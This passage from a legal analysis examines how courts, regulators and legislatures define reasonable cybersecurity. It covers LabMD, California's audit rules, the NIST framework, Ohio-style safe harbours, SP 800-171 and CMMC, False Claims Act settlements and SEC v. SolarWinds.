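LabMD was a cancer-testing laboratory. Its billing manager had installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on a work computer, exposing a 1,718-page file with personal information on about 9,300 people. A security firm, Tiversa, found the file in 2008, tried to sell LabMD its services and later passed the information to the FTC. In 2016 the FTC ruled that LabMD's security was an unfair practice and ordered it to set up a "comprehensive information security program" that was "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The FTC had used much the same wording in settlements for years.

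A federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the order in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). The judges assumed for the sake of argument that the FTC was right about LabMD's conduct. They traced the agency's theory to the common law of negligence, treating the company's failure as a careless invasion of consumers' privacy. But they objected to the remedy, because the order required LabMD to overhaul its security and included "precious little about how this is to be accomplished".

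The court explained the difficulty with a hypothetical dispute in which the FTC later asks a judge to punish LabMD for leaving out some security feature. The two sides' experts disagree about whether a reasonable programme would include the feature. The order does not mention it, so the judge has no basis for punishing the company. The judge could amend the order to require the feature, but the same dispute would arise over the next one, and the court would end up managing LabMD's security.

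*Wyndham* and *LabMD* are compatible because they concern different stages of a case. A general standard can be clear enough to judge what a company has already done, yet too vague for an order whose violation carries penalties. This limits the effect of *LabMD* on negligence claims, because a jury awarding damages judges past conduct and does not have to write instructions for the future.

For a regulator, though, *LabMD* makes a published list attractive. Companies can read it in advance, auditors know how to test against it, and the agency doesn't have to write and update technical rules itself. Under the FTC's 2019 settlement with D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, the company could comply by obtaining certification under an international standard for secure product development.

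A regulator under pressure to be specific can, however, write its own requirements. In January 2020 Andrew Smith, then head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, explained that the agency had made its orders more specific after *LabMD*. The new orders named measures such as staff training, access controls, encryption and prompt software updates, mostly without citing anyone's framework. Some lists would not solve the problem either. An order to avoid "insecure design" would be about as vague as the one LabMD received, whereas an auditor can check a CIS measure such as disabling unused network ports. *LabMD* also binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, although the FTC changed its orders nationally.

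### California's 2016 report

Two years before *LabMD*, California's Attorney General, Kamala Harris, had gone further than the FTC by naming one list as a minimum. A 2004 state law required businesses to use "reasonable security procedures and practices" to protect personal information but did not define the phrase. From 2012, organisations also had to notify the Attorney General of breaches affecting more than 500 Californians, and in February 2016 Harris published a report on those breaches. Its leading recommendation was the CIS Controls. Cooley's *California Attorney General's 2016 Data Breach Report* (2016) quotes the report's statements that the 20 controls "define a minimum level of information security" for every organisation that holds personal information, and that failure to implement all those that apply to an organisation "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

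Hogan Lovells' *Reasonable Security Becomes Reasonably Clear to the California Attorney General* called this an effort to "regulate-by-report". The report did not bind a court, because no legislature had voted on the CIS Controls and no agency had put them through the public consultation that precedes a regulation. But Harris's office enforced the 2004 law, and a company that ignored the report risked having to defend that choice to the same office.

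A critic on JD Supra argued that Harris had taken "an aspirational ceiling" and called it a reasonable floor, since many organisations would find it impossible to implement every control. The objection is serious under ordinary negligence principles. If most careful firms do not follow the whole list, it is not industry custom, and the burden of each control must still be weighed against the risk it reduces. The words "that apply" soften the rule because a firm can argue that a control does not suit its systems, but they also bring back much of the uncertainty that a definite list was supposed to remove.

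### California's audit rules

The state's next attempt came from the new California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). In 2020 California's voters approved a law that required the agency to make businesses carry out yearly cybersecurity audits if their data handling poses a significant risk. The agency adopted its rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

The rules cover businesses that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also cover businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million that handle the data of 250,000 consumers or households, or sensitive data on 50,000 consumers. Businesses with revenue above $100 million must certify their first audit by 1 April 2028, and the smallest have until 2030, according to Data Protection Report's *Getting ready for California's new cybersecurity audit requirements* (2026). The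 auditor may be an employee but must be independent of the security programme. An executive must certify to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business completed the audit and did not try to influence the auditor.

An auditor must assess 18 components of security, including authentication, encryption, network monitoring, secure coding and oversight of contractors, where they apply to the business. Dempsey argues in *California adopts Cybersecurity Audit Rule, outlining 'reasonable' cybersecurity* that this list is in effect the agency's definition of the reasonable security that California law requires. If so, the rules continue what Harris began, but more flexibly. The agency wrote its own list and lets the auditor judge which components apply, given the firm's size and the cost of each measure. It also dropped a draft requirement to explain why an omitted component was unnecessary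 and how other safeguards gave equivalent protection.

Businesses asked the CPPA to name frameworks whose use would count as compliance. The agency refused, reasoning that a firm can use a framework without having had a thorough and independent audit. The rule lets a firm reuse an audit done for another purpose if that audit meets all the requirements, "either on its own or through supplementation" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)*). The agency's example is an audit based on version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The CIS Controls, which Harris had treated as the minimum, get no special status.

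Existing frameworks remain useful in practice. Koenig, Stauss and colleagues (2026), in *CCPA Mandatory Cybersecurity Audits Are Coming*, compared the 18 components of California's audits with the CIS Controls, the NIST framework, the international standard ISO 27001 and New York's rules for financial firms. They found that most components had a close counterpart in each. They also cite the state's estimate that existing certifications could cut a company's compliance costs by about 30 per cent. But on their reading, none of the four frameworks requires an inventory organised by California's categories of personal information or a formal process for outsiders to report flaws, so following the CIS Controls completely would not be enough to meet California's requirements.

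The audits may also matter in private lawsuits. California lets consumers claim between $107 and $799 each, without proving a specific loss, when a breach results from a failure to maintain reasonable security. For a breach affecting 100,000 people, that comes to between $10.7 million and $79.9 million. An audit report must describe in detail any gaps that increase the risk to personal information, and Koenig and colleagues warn that plaintiffs may be able to obtain the report. The banks' expert in the TJX case based much of the argument on this kind of document.

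## The NIST Cybersecurity Framework and state safe harbours

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide to planning and managing an organisation's computer security. When NIST published it in 2014, several lawyers predicted that it would become the standard of care in negligence cases. The leading data breach cases don't settle whether they were right, because those cases ended before any court decided whether the defendant was careless. In 2018 Ohio's legislature gave firms a defence to negligence claims if they model their security on this framework or a comparable one, and other states have since passed similar laws.

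### How the framework works

In February 2013, after Congress had failed to pass a cybersecurity bill, President Obama ordered NIST to write a framework for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, drawing on existing voluntary standards. NIST published the first version a year later and revised it slightly in 2018.

The 2014 version divides security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each function has categories, which are divided into subcategories that describe outcomes instead of methods. New Jersey Lawyer's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* (2016) gives the example of access control, a category in the protect function. One outcome in this category is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of authorised users and devices. For methods, the framework refers readers to other documents, including SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue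 of security controls for federal agencies.

An organisation applies the framework by writing a Current Profile of the outcomes it already achieves and a Target Profile of the outcomes it wants to achieve. It chooses its own target outcomes, and the gap between the two profiles becomes its work plan. It can also place itself in one of four tiers, from "partial" to "adaptive", according to how formal and consistent its risk management is. NIST encourages organisations to move up a tier only if the benefit justifies the cost, so an organisation does not fail by being in the lowest tier.

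This makes the framework very different from a pass-or-fail list. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2024) examines one outcome under the respond function, in which the organisation either mitigates newly found vulnerabilities or documents them as "accepted risks". The controls the framework cites for this outcome let each organisation decide how often to review its risks and how quickly to repair flaws. If two hospitals learned of the same flaw, one could repair it within a week and the other could record a decision to leave it for a year, and both would have achieved the outcome. By contrast, a shop that keeps magnetic-stripe data after a sale breaks the payment card standard whatever its reasons.

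NIST released version 2.0 of the framework in February 2024, adding a sixth function, govern, which covers how an organisation's leaders set security strategy, assign responsibility and oversee risk. The new version also covers organisations of every size and sector, so a retailer or restaurant chain can no longer object that NIST wrote the framework for power companies. It still sets no minimum for organisations to meet.

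### The forecasts and the cases

In the month NIST released the framework, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) warned that litigants would present it as "a de facto standard of care" after cyber incidents. In *And the Cobbler's Children Have No Shoes*, Rosenzweig reported that many people expected the same, and asked what could be more negligent than failing to meet a minimum set by NIST.

Proia and a co-author described two ways courts might use the framework to decide whether a firm had taken reasonable care. A court that weighs the burden of a precaution against the risk, as in the Hand formula, could ask how much the framework would have cost to implement and whether it would have prevented the harm. A court that looks to industry practice could treat the framework as a record of that practice, particularly if many firms had adopted it. They also expected defendants to argue that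 a firm that followed the framework had taken reasonable care.

Regulators acted before the courts did. Rosenzweig noted that when the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that it would examine the cybersecurity of 50 brokers and investment advisers, it took much of its questionnaire from the framework.

The early court cases reveal little about the framework, partly because the attacks on Wyndham, Sony and Target all came before NIST published it in February 2014. A plaintiff cannot easily blame a company for ignoring a document that did not yet exist. Proia and a co-author relied on the Sony litigation, in which a federal court in California suggested that Sony's failure to use industry-standard cryptography was enough for customers to allege a breach of duty. That ruling supports using industry standards in data breach cases generally, but it concerned only what the customers had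 alleged and did not involve the NIST framework.

Complaints in newer data breach class actions often cite the framework directly. A common form alleges that the defendant failed to meet the framework's "minimum standards" and lists individual outcomes by their codes, but the framework has no minimum standards. A judge who allows such a complaint to proceed does not decide whether the framework defines reasonable care. The courts in *Target*, *Wawa* and *Wyndham* made no finding of breach on any basis, and neither did Pennsylvania's highest court in its most important data breach case.

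### Dittman v. UPMC

UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, required its employees to provide Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details. Thieves copied the records of all 62,000 current and former employees and used some of them to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees sued in June 2014, alleging that UPMC had not met "current data security industry standards" because it lacked proper encryption, adequate firewalls and an adequate system for checking users' identities (*Dittman v. UPMC*, Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 2018).

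The trial judge dismissed the negligence claim under the economic loss doctrine and declined to recognise a duty to protect data. The judge reasoned that there were no generally accepted standards of care for protecting data, and did not think that expert witnesses and juries could develop them case by case. The judge also feared "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits". An intermediate court agreed that UPMC owed no duty.

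The state Supreme Court reversed both rulings in November 2018. It held that the case fell under an existing duty, which requires a person whose own conduct creates a risk to take reasonable care to protect others from it. The employees alleged that UPMC had created such a risk by collecting their data and storing it without adequate protection on internet-connected computers. The thieves' crime did not remove the duty, since UPMC should have realised that someone might exploit those weaknesses. Judge Magnuson had reasoned similarly about Target's conduct.

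On economic loss, the court adopted a rule that depends on whether the duty exists independently of any contract, and this rule later helped the credit unions suing Wawa. The court rejected a narrower reading of Pennsylvania law, which a federal appeals court had adopted ten years earlier when it barred Sovereign Bank's negligence claim against BJ's.

Chief Justice Saylor (2018) agreed that the case should continue but would have based the duty on the special relationship between employer and employee. Saylor also wanted to keep the economic loss doctrine as a limit on liability, while allowing employees to recover at least the reasonable cost of containing the harm. The majority instead based the duty on risky conduct, which matters to people who are not employees. Chwastyk, a Pennsylvania lawyer, thinks this reasoning could cover anyone who collects personal information without protecting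 it adequately.

Ropes & Gray (2019) described *Dittman* as the first decision in which a state supreme court formally recognised this duty. The court only assumed that the employees' allegations were true, but Security Boulevard's *Prudent Security Admin* (2019) incorrectly reported that it had found that UPMC violated its duty. Neither the majority nor Saylor mentioned NIST, and the law firm Poyner Spruill pointed out that the court did not discuss which technical measures would satisfy the standard of care.

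The opinions also do not contain the maxim, sometimes attributed to the case, that what is usually done is not always what ought to be done. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes had already written something close to it for the US Supreme Court in a 1903 railway case, *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer*, and Hand applied the same principle to the tugs.

*Dittman* therefore did not resolve the trial judge's concern that no accepted standard existed. A jury would have had to decide what a careful employer does, probably after hearing experts discuss frameworks such as NIST's, but the parties settled first. KDKA's *UPMC Finalizes $2.65 Million Settlement For 2014 Employee Data Breach* reported that a judge approved a payment of $2.65 million. UPMC admitted no wrongdoing.

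### Whether an open framework can set a standard of care

Companies often asked the FTC whether following the framework would satisfy the agency. In August 2016, FTC staff replied that "there's really no such thing as 'complying with the Framework'", because it contains no specific requirements (FTC, 2016). But they considered the framework consistent with the FTC's own approach and sorted the agency's past cases under its five functions. Twitter, for example, had allegedly given almost all its employees administrative control of its system, a failure to protect. The restaurant chain Dave & Buster's had allegedly not monitored its network for intruders, a failure to detect.

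The FTC staff used the framework as a list of subjects that a careful firm should have considered. This works well if the firm neglected a subject altogether, but is less helpful if the dispute is over whether the firm did enough about it.

Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks this problem makes NIST's frameworks unsuitable as a standard of care. Choi notes that in 1965 Congress told NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to recommend uniform computing standards for the federal government. NIST succeeded with narrow subjects such as data formats, and later with encryption. An encryption algorithm performs one mathematical function, so experts can compare rival designs and test whether a product implements the chosen one correctly.

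NIST's broader standards for producing software were much less successful. In 1976 it published detailed guidance on documenting programs, but in 1982 it admitted that many software users did not know about it. In 1983 it advised developers to plan all their testing at the start of a project, but let the plan's content depend on the project's size, budget and schedule. Commercial developers ignored this approach and produced cheaper and better software.

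Choi argues that NIST learned from these failures and stopped trying to make practice uniform. Under the recent frameworks, organisations assess their own risks and choose their own precautions, so a firm can adopt one without changing anything it does. Two firms in the same tier may have very different security, and a higher tier does not mean a lower chance of a break-in. Choi concludes that adopting the framework cannot prove reasonable care. Choi also considers ignoring the framework weak evidence of carelessness, because there is no clear evidence that following it leads to better results. Choi makes similar criticisms of NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgement.

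One reply is that a flexible framework attracts wide participation, which NIST could later use to press for higher standards. Choi answers that participation means little if no firm can fail, and sees no sign that NIST has objective measures ready to introduce. Choi does not expect a new agency to do better, because software experts disagree about how to measure quality.

*Locking Down "Reasonable" Cybersecurity Duty* (Tschider, 2023) examines how judges and lawyers can apply such flexible standards. Choi quotes Tschider as saying that these standards create "great difficulty" for courts trying to decide whether a firm's security was reasonable. A break-in doesn't prove that security was unreasonable, because skilled attackers sometimes defeat strong defences. Tschider proposes dividing the inquiry into a "static" duty, based on industry practice, and a "dynamic" duty, based on the particular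 risks the firm faced. A court could then use published frameworks for the static part and the firm's own risk assessments for the dynamic part.

Other scholars see more agreement among the frameworks. In *The Duty of Data Security* (2019), which Choi cites as an opposing view, William McGeveran argued that the "peaceful coexistence" of NIST's framework and independent industry standards reflects broad expert consensus about the core of the duty. Shackelford and colleagues found in 2023 that state laws seemed to be converging on a combination of the NIST framework and the CIS Controls. They also said that most small and medium-sized businesses use the NIST framework. Such wide use would help a plaintiff argue that the framework is custom.

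Choi's objection largely addresses a different question from the one on which McGeveran and Shackelford found agreement. They found agreement about which subjects a security programme should cover, as Koenig and colleagues later did when they compared California's audit components with four frameworks. Choi's objection concerns how much a firm must do about each subject. If a company never monitored its network, an expert can testify that every major framework includes monitoring, and the jury does not need a numerical threshold. If the company did monitor its network but took ten days to act on an alarm, the NIST framework sets no deadline, so the expert would have to find one elsewhere, perhaps in the practice of similar firms or a more specific standard.

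Using the framework can also create evidence about an individual firm, which Choi's criticism does not rule out. A firm's Current Profile may list weaknesses it knew about, and its Target Profile lists outcomes it considered worth achieving. A plaintiff could use these documents much as the banks' expert used TJX's audit reports. A note that the firm accepted a risk would prove that it knew of the danger, but could also help the defence if it showed that the firm had sensibly weighed the risk against the cost of removing it.

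### Ohio's Data Protection Act

Ohio's Data Protection Act created a separate defence for firms whose security programmes follow a recognised framework, but it did not declare the NIST framework to be the standard of care. Governor John Kasich signed the Act in August 2018, as Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* reports, and it took effect that November.

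Almost any business that handles personal information can qualify for Ohio's safe harbour. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018), it must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity programme that includes administrative, technical and physical safeguards for personal information, such as Social Security numbers linked to names. The defence can also cover "restricted information", a wider category of data that identifies individuals and could expose them to fraud, if the programme protects it.

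The programme must guard against anticipated threats. Its scale must reflect the firm's size and complexity, the nature of its activities, the sensitivity of the information, the cost and availability of security tools, and the firm's resources (Locke Lord, 2018). The FTC considers much the same factors when it decides whether security is reasonable.

The programme must also "reasonably conform" to a recognised framework. The Ohio Revised Code's *Reasonable Conformance* (2018) defines this phrase circularly: a programme qualifies if it "reasonably conforms to the current version" of a framework on the state's list, or of a combination of them. The list includes the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, two more detailed NIST publications, the CIS Controls and the ISO 27000 family of international standards. Firms have a year to conform to a revised framework, so those relying on NIST's had until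 February 2025 to adapt to version 2.0. Graves had objected to a similar feature of the Texas payment card bill.

According to the Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019), hospitals and banks can also qualify by following the federal security rules that already bind them. A business that relies on the payment card standard must also follow another listed framework. The law firm ZwillGen could not see why anyone would choose this option when a single framework is enough.

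A firm that meets these conditions has a defence to any tort claim, brought under Ohio law or in Ohio's courts, alleging that its failure to implement reasonable security controls caused a data breach. The defence covers negligence and invasion of privacy. It does not cover contract claims, as Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs (2018) point out, so a business customer can still sue over a broken promise about security. It also does not prevent the FTC from bringing a case under federal law. The legislature declared that the Act sets no minimum security standard, so a plaintiff cannot argue that a firm without a qualifying programme is negligent per se.

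The Act creates an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. A firm that proves its programme qualified can defeat the claim even if a jury would have found one of its decisions careless. For example, a company might run a thorough programme but overlook one server that needed an urgent update. The plaintiff would ordinarily focus on that server, but the Act lets the company defend itself by showing that its programme as a whole qualified.

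Proving that a programme qualifies may be difficult. Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs and ZwillGen note that NIST has no standard process for certifying firms. The FTC's staff had already written that nobody can "comply" with NIST's framework, yet an Ohio defendant has to persuade a court that it reasonably conformed to it. Experts will probably dispute what was reasonable for a firm of that size, and a safe harbour ought to avoid such disputes. Choi's criticism is strongest here, because the framework excludes so few practices that conforming to it is weak evidence of good security.

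The Act also requires a firm to comply with its own written programme, which gives plaintiffs something more definite to challenge. After a break-in, investigators may find that staff had departed from company policy, for example by leaving an old account active. The Act requires only reasonable conformity to the outside framework, but it does not use the word "reasonably" when it requires compliance with the programme. A court would have to decide whether a single lapse forfeits the defence. If it does, the Act protects few of the firms that need it, because break-ins often result from a lapse.

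### Later state laws

Utah's Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act (2021) resembles Ohio's but also covers claims that a firm responded badly to a breach or failed to notify people properly. It denies the defence to a firm that knew of a specific threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. Under a rule like this, Target's alleged failure to act on its security alarms would have made the defence hard to claim.

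Iowa also followed Ohio's model in 2023, with an unusual test for the scale of a programme. The statute treats the scale as appropriate if the programme costs at least as much to run as the firm's "maximum probable loss" from a data breach, which is the possible damage multiplied by its probability. This loss figure is close to the right-hand side of Hand's inequality, but Hand compared the cost of one missing precaution with the risk it would have reduced, while Iowa's test compares the firm's total spending with its total risk. A firm could therefore pass by spending a large sum on the wrong measures.

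Connecticut and Texas offer less protection. Connecticut's 2021 law protects firms that follow a recognised framework from punitive damages only, which courts award to punish a defendant rather than to compensate the victim. It does not protect firms guilty of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The Texas law of 2025 also covers only punitive damages and applies only to businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Firms with fewer than 20 employees need basic measures such as password rules and staff training, those with 20 to 99 need the first group of CIS Controls, and larger ones need a full framework such as NIST's. These tiers give small firms a more definite test than Ohio's five factors do.

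A 2024 Tennessee law bars class actions over a cybersecurity event unless the defendant was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. This protection applies whether or not the firm follows a framework, so it gives firms no particular reason to adopt one. A separate Tennessee privacy law, in force since July 2025, gives companies a defence to alleged violations of that law if they maintain a privacy programme based on NIST's Privacy Framework, a companion to the Cybersecurity Framework. Oklahoma's amended breach notification law, in force since January 2026, protects firms from civil penalties if they used "reasonable safeguards" and gave proper notice. It describes those safeguards in general terms and does not require a named framework.

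No defendant is widely reported to have defeated a data breach claim with one of these general safe harbours. This is only weak evidence about how well they work, because trial courts do not publish all their rulings and firms can use the defence to negotiate a better settlement. The Ohio defence is also unlikely to succeed early in a case, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss normally looks only at the plaintiff's complaint, while the defence depends on the firm's own records and on expert evidence about its programme. The firm would have to give the plaintiff those records and keep litigating past the stage at which UPMC, Target and Wyndham won or lost their main legal arguments. All three later settled. In Connecticut and Texas, a court would consider the safe harbour only if the plaintiff had a serious claim to punitive damages.

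## Government contracts and false claims of compliance: NIST SP 800-171

NIST SP 800-171 lists security requirements for contractors that hold sensitive federal information. NIST cannot require companies to follow it, but the Defense Department has written it into contracts and makes contractors report how fully they comply. A contractor that knowingly files a false report may owe up to three times the government's loss, even if no breach occurred.

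### How the list became a contract term

The requirements on the list protect controlled unclassified information, the government's term for information that is not secret but that a law or government policy requires agencies to safeguard. Technical drawings of military parts are a common example.

NIST first published SP 800-171 in 2015, adapting it from its SP 800-53 catalogue. Revision 2, the version that defence contractors must follow, has 110 requirements. They include limiting access to authorised users, keeping records of what users do, and asking for a second proof of identity besides a password. An assessor can mark each requirement as met or not met, whereas the NIST Cybersecurity Framework lets each organisation choose its own targets.

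The Defense Department (also called the Department of War under the current administration) made the list binding through a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause requires contractors to provide "adequate" security by implementing SP 800-171 (Mayer Brown, 2026), which they had to do by the end of 2017. They must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and include the clause in subcontracts that involve the protected information, so the duty passes down the supply chain, as it does with PCI DSS.

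The clause refers to whichever version of the list is current when the department invites bids. New contracts would have required Revision 3 as soon as NIST issued it in May 2024, so the department ordered its buyers to keep using Revision 2. Graves had warned of a similar problem in the Texas payment card bill. *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a chronology by the compliance software vendor Secureframe, reports that a federal rule to adopt Revision 3 appeared on the government's agenda in July 2026, but that the department had not published it by early September.

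### Self-assessment and the stalled move to outside audits

At first a contractor accepted the clause by signing the contract, and the department rarely checked whether the contractor complied. In 2019 its inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. Some had weak passwords or did not use multifactor authentication, both of which NIST SP 800-171 addresses directly.

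From late 2020 the department required contractors to assess themselves and enter a score in a government database. The score starts at 110 and falls by one, three or five points for each missing requirement, depending on its importance, so the lowest possible score is minus 203. In most cases the contractor calculated the score itself.

GAO's *DOD Should Address External Factors That Could Impede Program Implementation* (2026) recounts that the department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme (CMMC) in 2020 to make sure contractors complied. CMMC has three levels. Level 1 covers routine contract information and has 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and uses the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. Level 3 adds requirements for the most sensitive work. After years of redesign, a rule in the Federal Register (2025) put the programme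 into defence contracts.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) describes the four phases the department planned. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and required self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. From November 2026, Phase 2 would have required some Level 2 contractors to pass an assessment by an accredited outside firm. Government assessors would have examined Level 3 contractors from November 2027, and every defence contract would have required one of the three levels from November 2028.

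On 13 July 2026, before CMMC Phase 2 had started, the Department of War suspended it and the later phases and began a review. Phase 1 therefore still applies. Under it, a Level 2 contractor assesses itself every three years, and one of its officials affirms each year that it still complies. The department still carries out some assessments of its own, and the contract clause remains in force. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* likewise says that the department stopped one way of verifying compliance but left the duty to protect the information in place.

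Cost was the main reason for the suspension. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" in the announcement reproduced in Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* that industry executives had warned that the programme was driving small suppliers out of military work. The department relied on estimates that outside certification would cost a small firm about $593,800, against $388,600 for a self-assessment. On those figures, most of the expense comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which the suspension did not remove. Assessors were also scarce. Secureframe's chronology counted 103 approved assessment firms in March 2026, when 1,074 organisations had Level 2 certificates in an industry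 of at least 200,000.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms and so has an interest in the outcome, told the review that self-assessment had already failed and that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". Its concern has some independent support. In August, Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high.

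SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the review supported the pause. Davies argued that the programme relied too heavily on assessments made at a single point in time, and the payment card breaches also support this objection. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force running the review had outlined short- and medium-term changes.

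Some contractors may still need an outside certificate because their customers want one. Before the suspension, L3Harris Missile Solutions had told suppliers that handle the protected information to prove their certification by 30 July where the main contract required it. Taft's *DoW Review Pauses Parts of the CMMC Program* advises large contractors to check whether their subcontracts independently require certification, because the suspension covers only the department's own requirements.

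### How a wrong score becomes a false claim

The False Claims Act, a federal law from the Civil War, penalises anyone who knowingly asks the government for money on false grounds. A contractor that misreports its security and then sends an invoice can violate it. The government argues that it was injured because it paid for protected data and received something less. It does not have to find a customer who lost money or prove that the missing measure would have stopped an attack, which are the elements on which many negligence claims over data breaches fail.

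In other respects the Act is harder to use than negligence. The contractor must have known that its statement was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or acted with reckless disregard for the truth. A careless mistake is not enough. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could have influenced the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court added that when the government keeps paying despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence the violation was not material.

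The Act lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. When a former head of cybersecurity at Aerojet Rocketdyne, a maker of rocket engines, sued the company, Aerojet argued that the government knew defence contractors generally did not fully comply. In 2019 a federal judge in California let the case continue, reasoning that even if the government never expected full compliance, the extent of a company's compliance could still matter to it. Hand likewise did not accept a trade's common failings as an excuse in the tugs case. Aerojet and the whistleblower settled in April 2022, on the second day of trial. That July the Justice Department announced that Aerojet would pay $9 million to resolve allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. The settlement did not depend on proof of a breach.

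The scoring system has since made such allegations much easier to state. A lawyer quoted in Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026) called the MORSECORP case "almost a roadmap of what not to do". The company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told it that its real score was minus 142, but it did not correct the record until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. It paid $4.6 million in 2025.

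LOGZONE, a logistics contractor for the Navy, gave itself a perfect score of 110 for compliance with NIST SP 800-171, but government assessors later scored it at minus 170 (National Law Review, *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement*, 2026). In June 2026 it agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act. The allegations against LOGZONE and MORSECORP concerned missing controls and inaccurate scores, not stolen data.

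A company can also inherit liability of this kind. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought Raytheon's cybersecurity business, paid $8.4 million over claims that Raytheon had not implemented SP 800-171 on a system used for defence work. That case, too, came from a whistleblower and did not allege a break-in. The case against Aero Turbine, an aircraft engine repair company, did involve a disclosure. The company allegedly failed to implement some controls between 2018 and 2020 and let an Egyptian software company see files containing sensitive defence information. Mondaq's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims with PE Firm and Government Contractors* notes that the settlement also covered the private equity firm that controlled Aero Turbine. The two paid $1.75 million, less than several companies that had lost no data.

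Hogan Lovells (2026) counted seven cybersecurity settlements under the Act in 2025, mostly from whistleblowers' suits, and found that the Justice Department rarely takes such cases to court itself. The settlement amounts also suggest that it does not expect to recover everything the government paid under a contract. Enforcement continued after the department suspended outside audits. On 1 September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay $2,042,518 over one business unit's alleged failure to meet the cybersecurity terms of a defence contract, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*.

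These settlements contain no findings of liability, so they do not establish how a court would interpret any particular requirement, but they show what evidence the government looks for. The law blog Byte Back (2026) warned that during the suspension a contractor's score could become "Exhibit A" in an investigation. The company alone is responsible for that score because no outside assessor is involved.

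### SEC v. SolarWinds

SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks, made its security claims voluntarily. In late 2017 it published a Security Statement on its website, largely to answer customers' questions. The statement said that SolarWinds followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, developed its software securely, monitored its network, enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to what their jobs required.

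In December 2020 SolarWinds disclosed that hackers had inserted malicious code into updates of its Orion product. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. About 18,000 customers may have installed the affected updates, but the hackers later broke into far fewer of them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that the Security Statement had misled investors, because internal documents described serious weaknesses in the same areas. It disputed the claim that SolarWinds followed the NIST framework, citing internal assessments that had found many controls missing. SolarWinds answered that following the framework means using it to evaluate one's security and does not promise a particular result. FTC staff had taken much the same view in 2016.

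Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He rejected the SEC's claim that poor cybersecurity broke a law requiring public companies to keep adequate internal accounting controls, holding that the law concerns financial accounting and does not give the SEC general authority over computer security. He also rejected claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts in which the company praised its commitment to security, because these statements were too vague for investors to rely on. He dismissed the claims about the company's warnings to investors and its first report of the attack as well.

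The judge allowed the fraud claim based on the Security Statement to proceed. SolarWinds argued that it had written the statement for customers, but the judge held that investors could read it too, since it was on a public website. The judge based the ruling on what the statement said about access and passwords, where the SEC had alleged specific facts that contradicted it. The ruling did not decide whether the company's claim to follow the NIST framework was false.

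The SEC dropped the remaining claims before trial, in November 2025, and cannot bring them again. It said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The company had already paid $26 million to settle a separate shareholder suit.

SolarWinds faced a fraud claim over how it described its security, but the attempt to punish the weak security itself under accounting law failed. A company that had published nothing would have avoided the fraud claim, though it might have lost customers, and people harmed by a breach could still have sued for negligence. Claiming to follow a framework is probably riskier when the framework is precise. An investigator can check a claimed score of 110 against the contractor's systems, one requirement at a time, but would find it much harder to disprove a claim to follow a framework that sets no minimum.

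### Contract terms for AI systems

Federal buyers have begun to add terms about AI to their contracts, but so far most of these terms have not concerned security frameworks. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require suppliers of large language models to meet principles of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchasing terms for much of the government, proposed a clause covering, among other subjects, the use of government data and the reporting of security incidents.

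Congress has ordered a security framework for AI that is closer to SP 800-171. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to write the framework for the AI systems it buys, covering risks such as tampering and model theft. The department is to build on existing programmes such as CMMC and add the framework to its purchasing rules. No contract clause implementing it appears to be in force yet. If the department adopts such a clause and requires suppliers to affirm compliance, the False Claims Act will apply to those affirmations as it does to scores under SP 800-171. Some private buyers already ask for certificates under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents.

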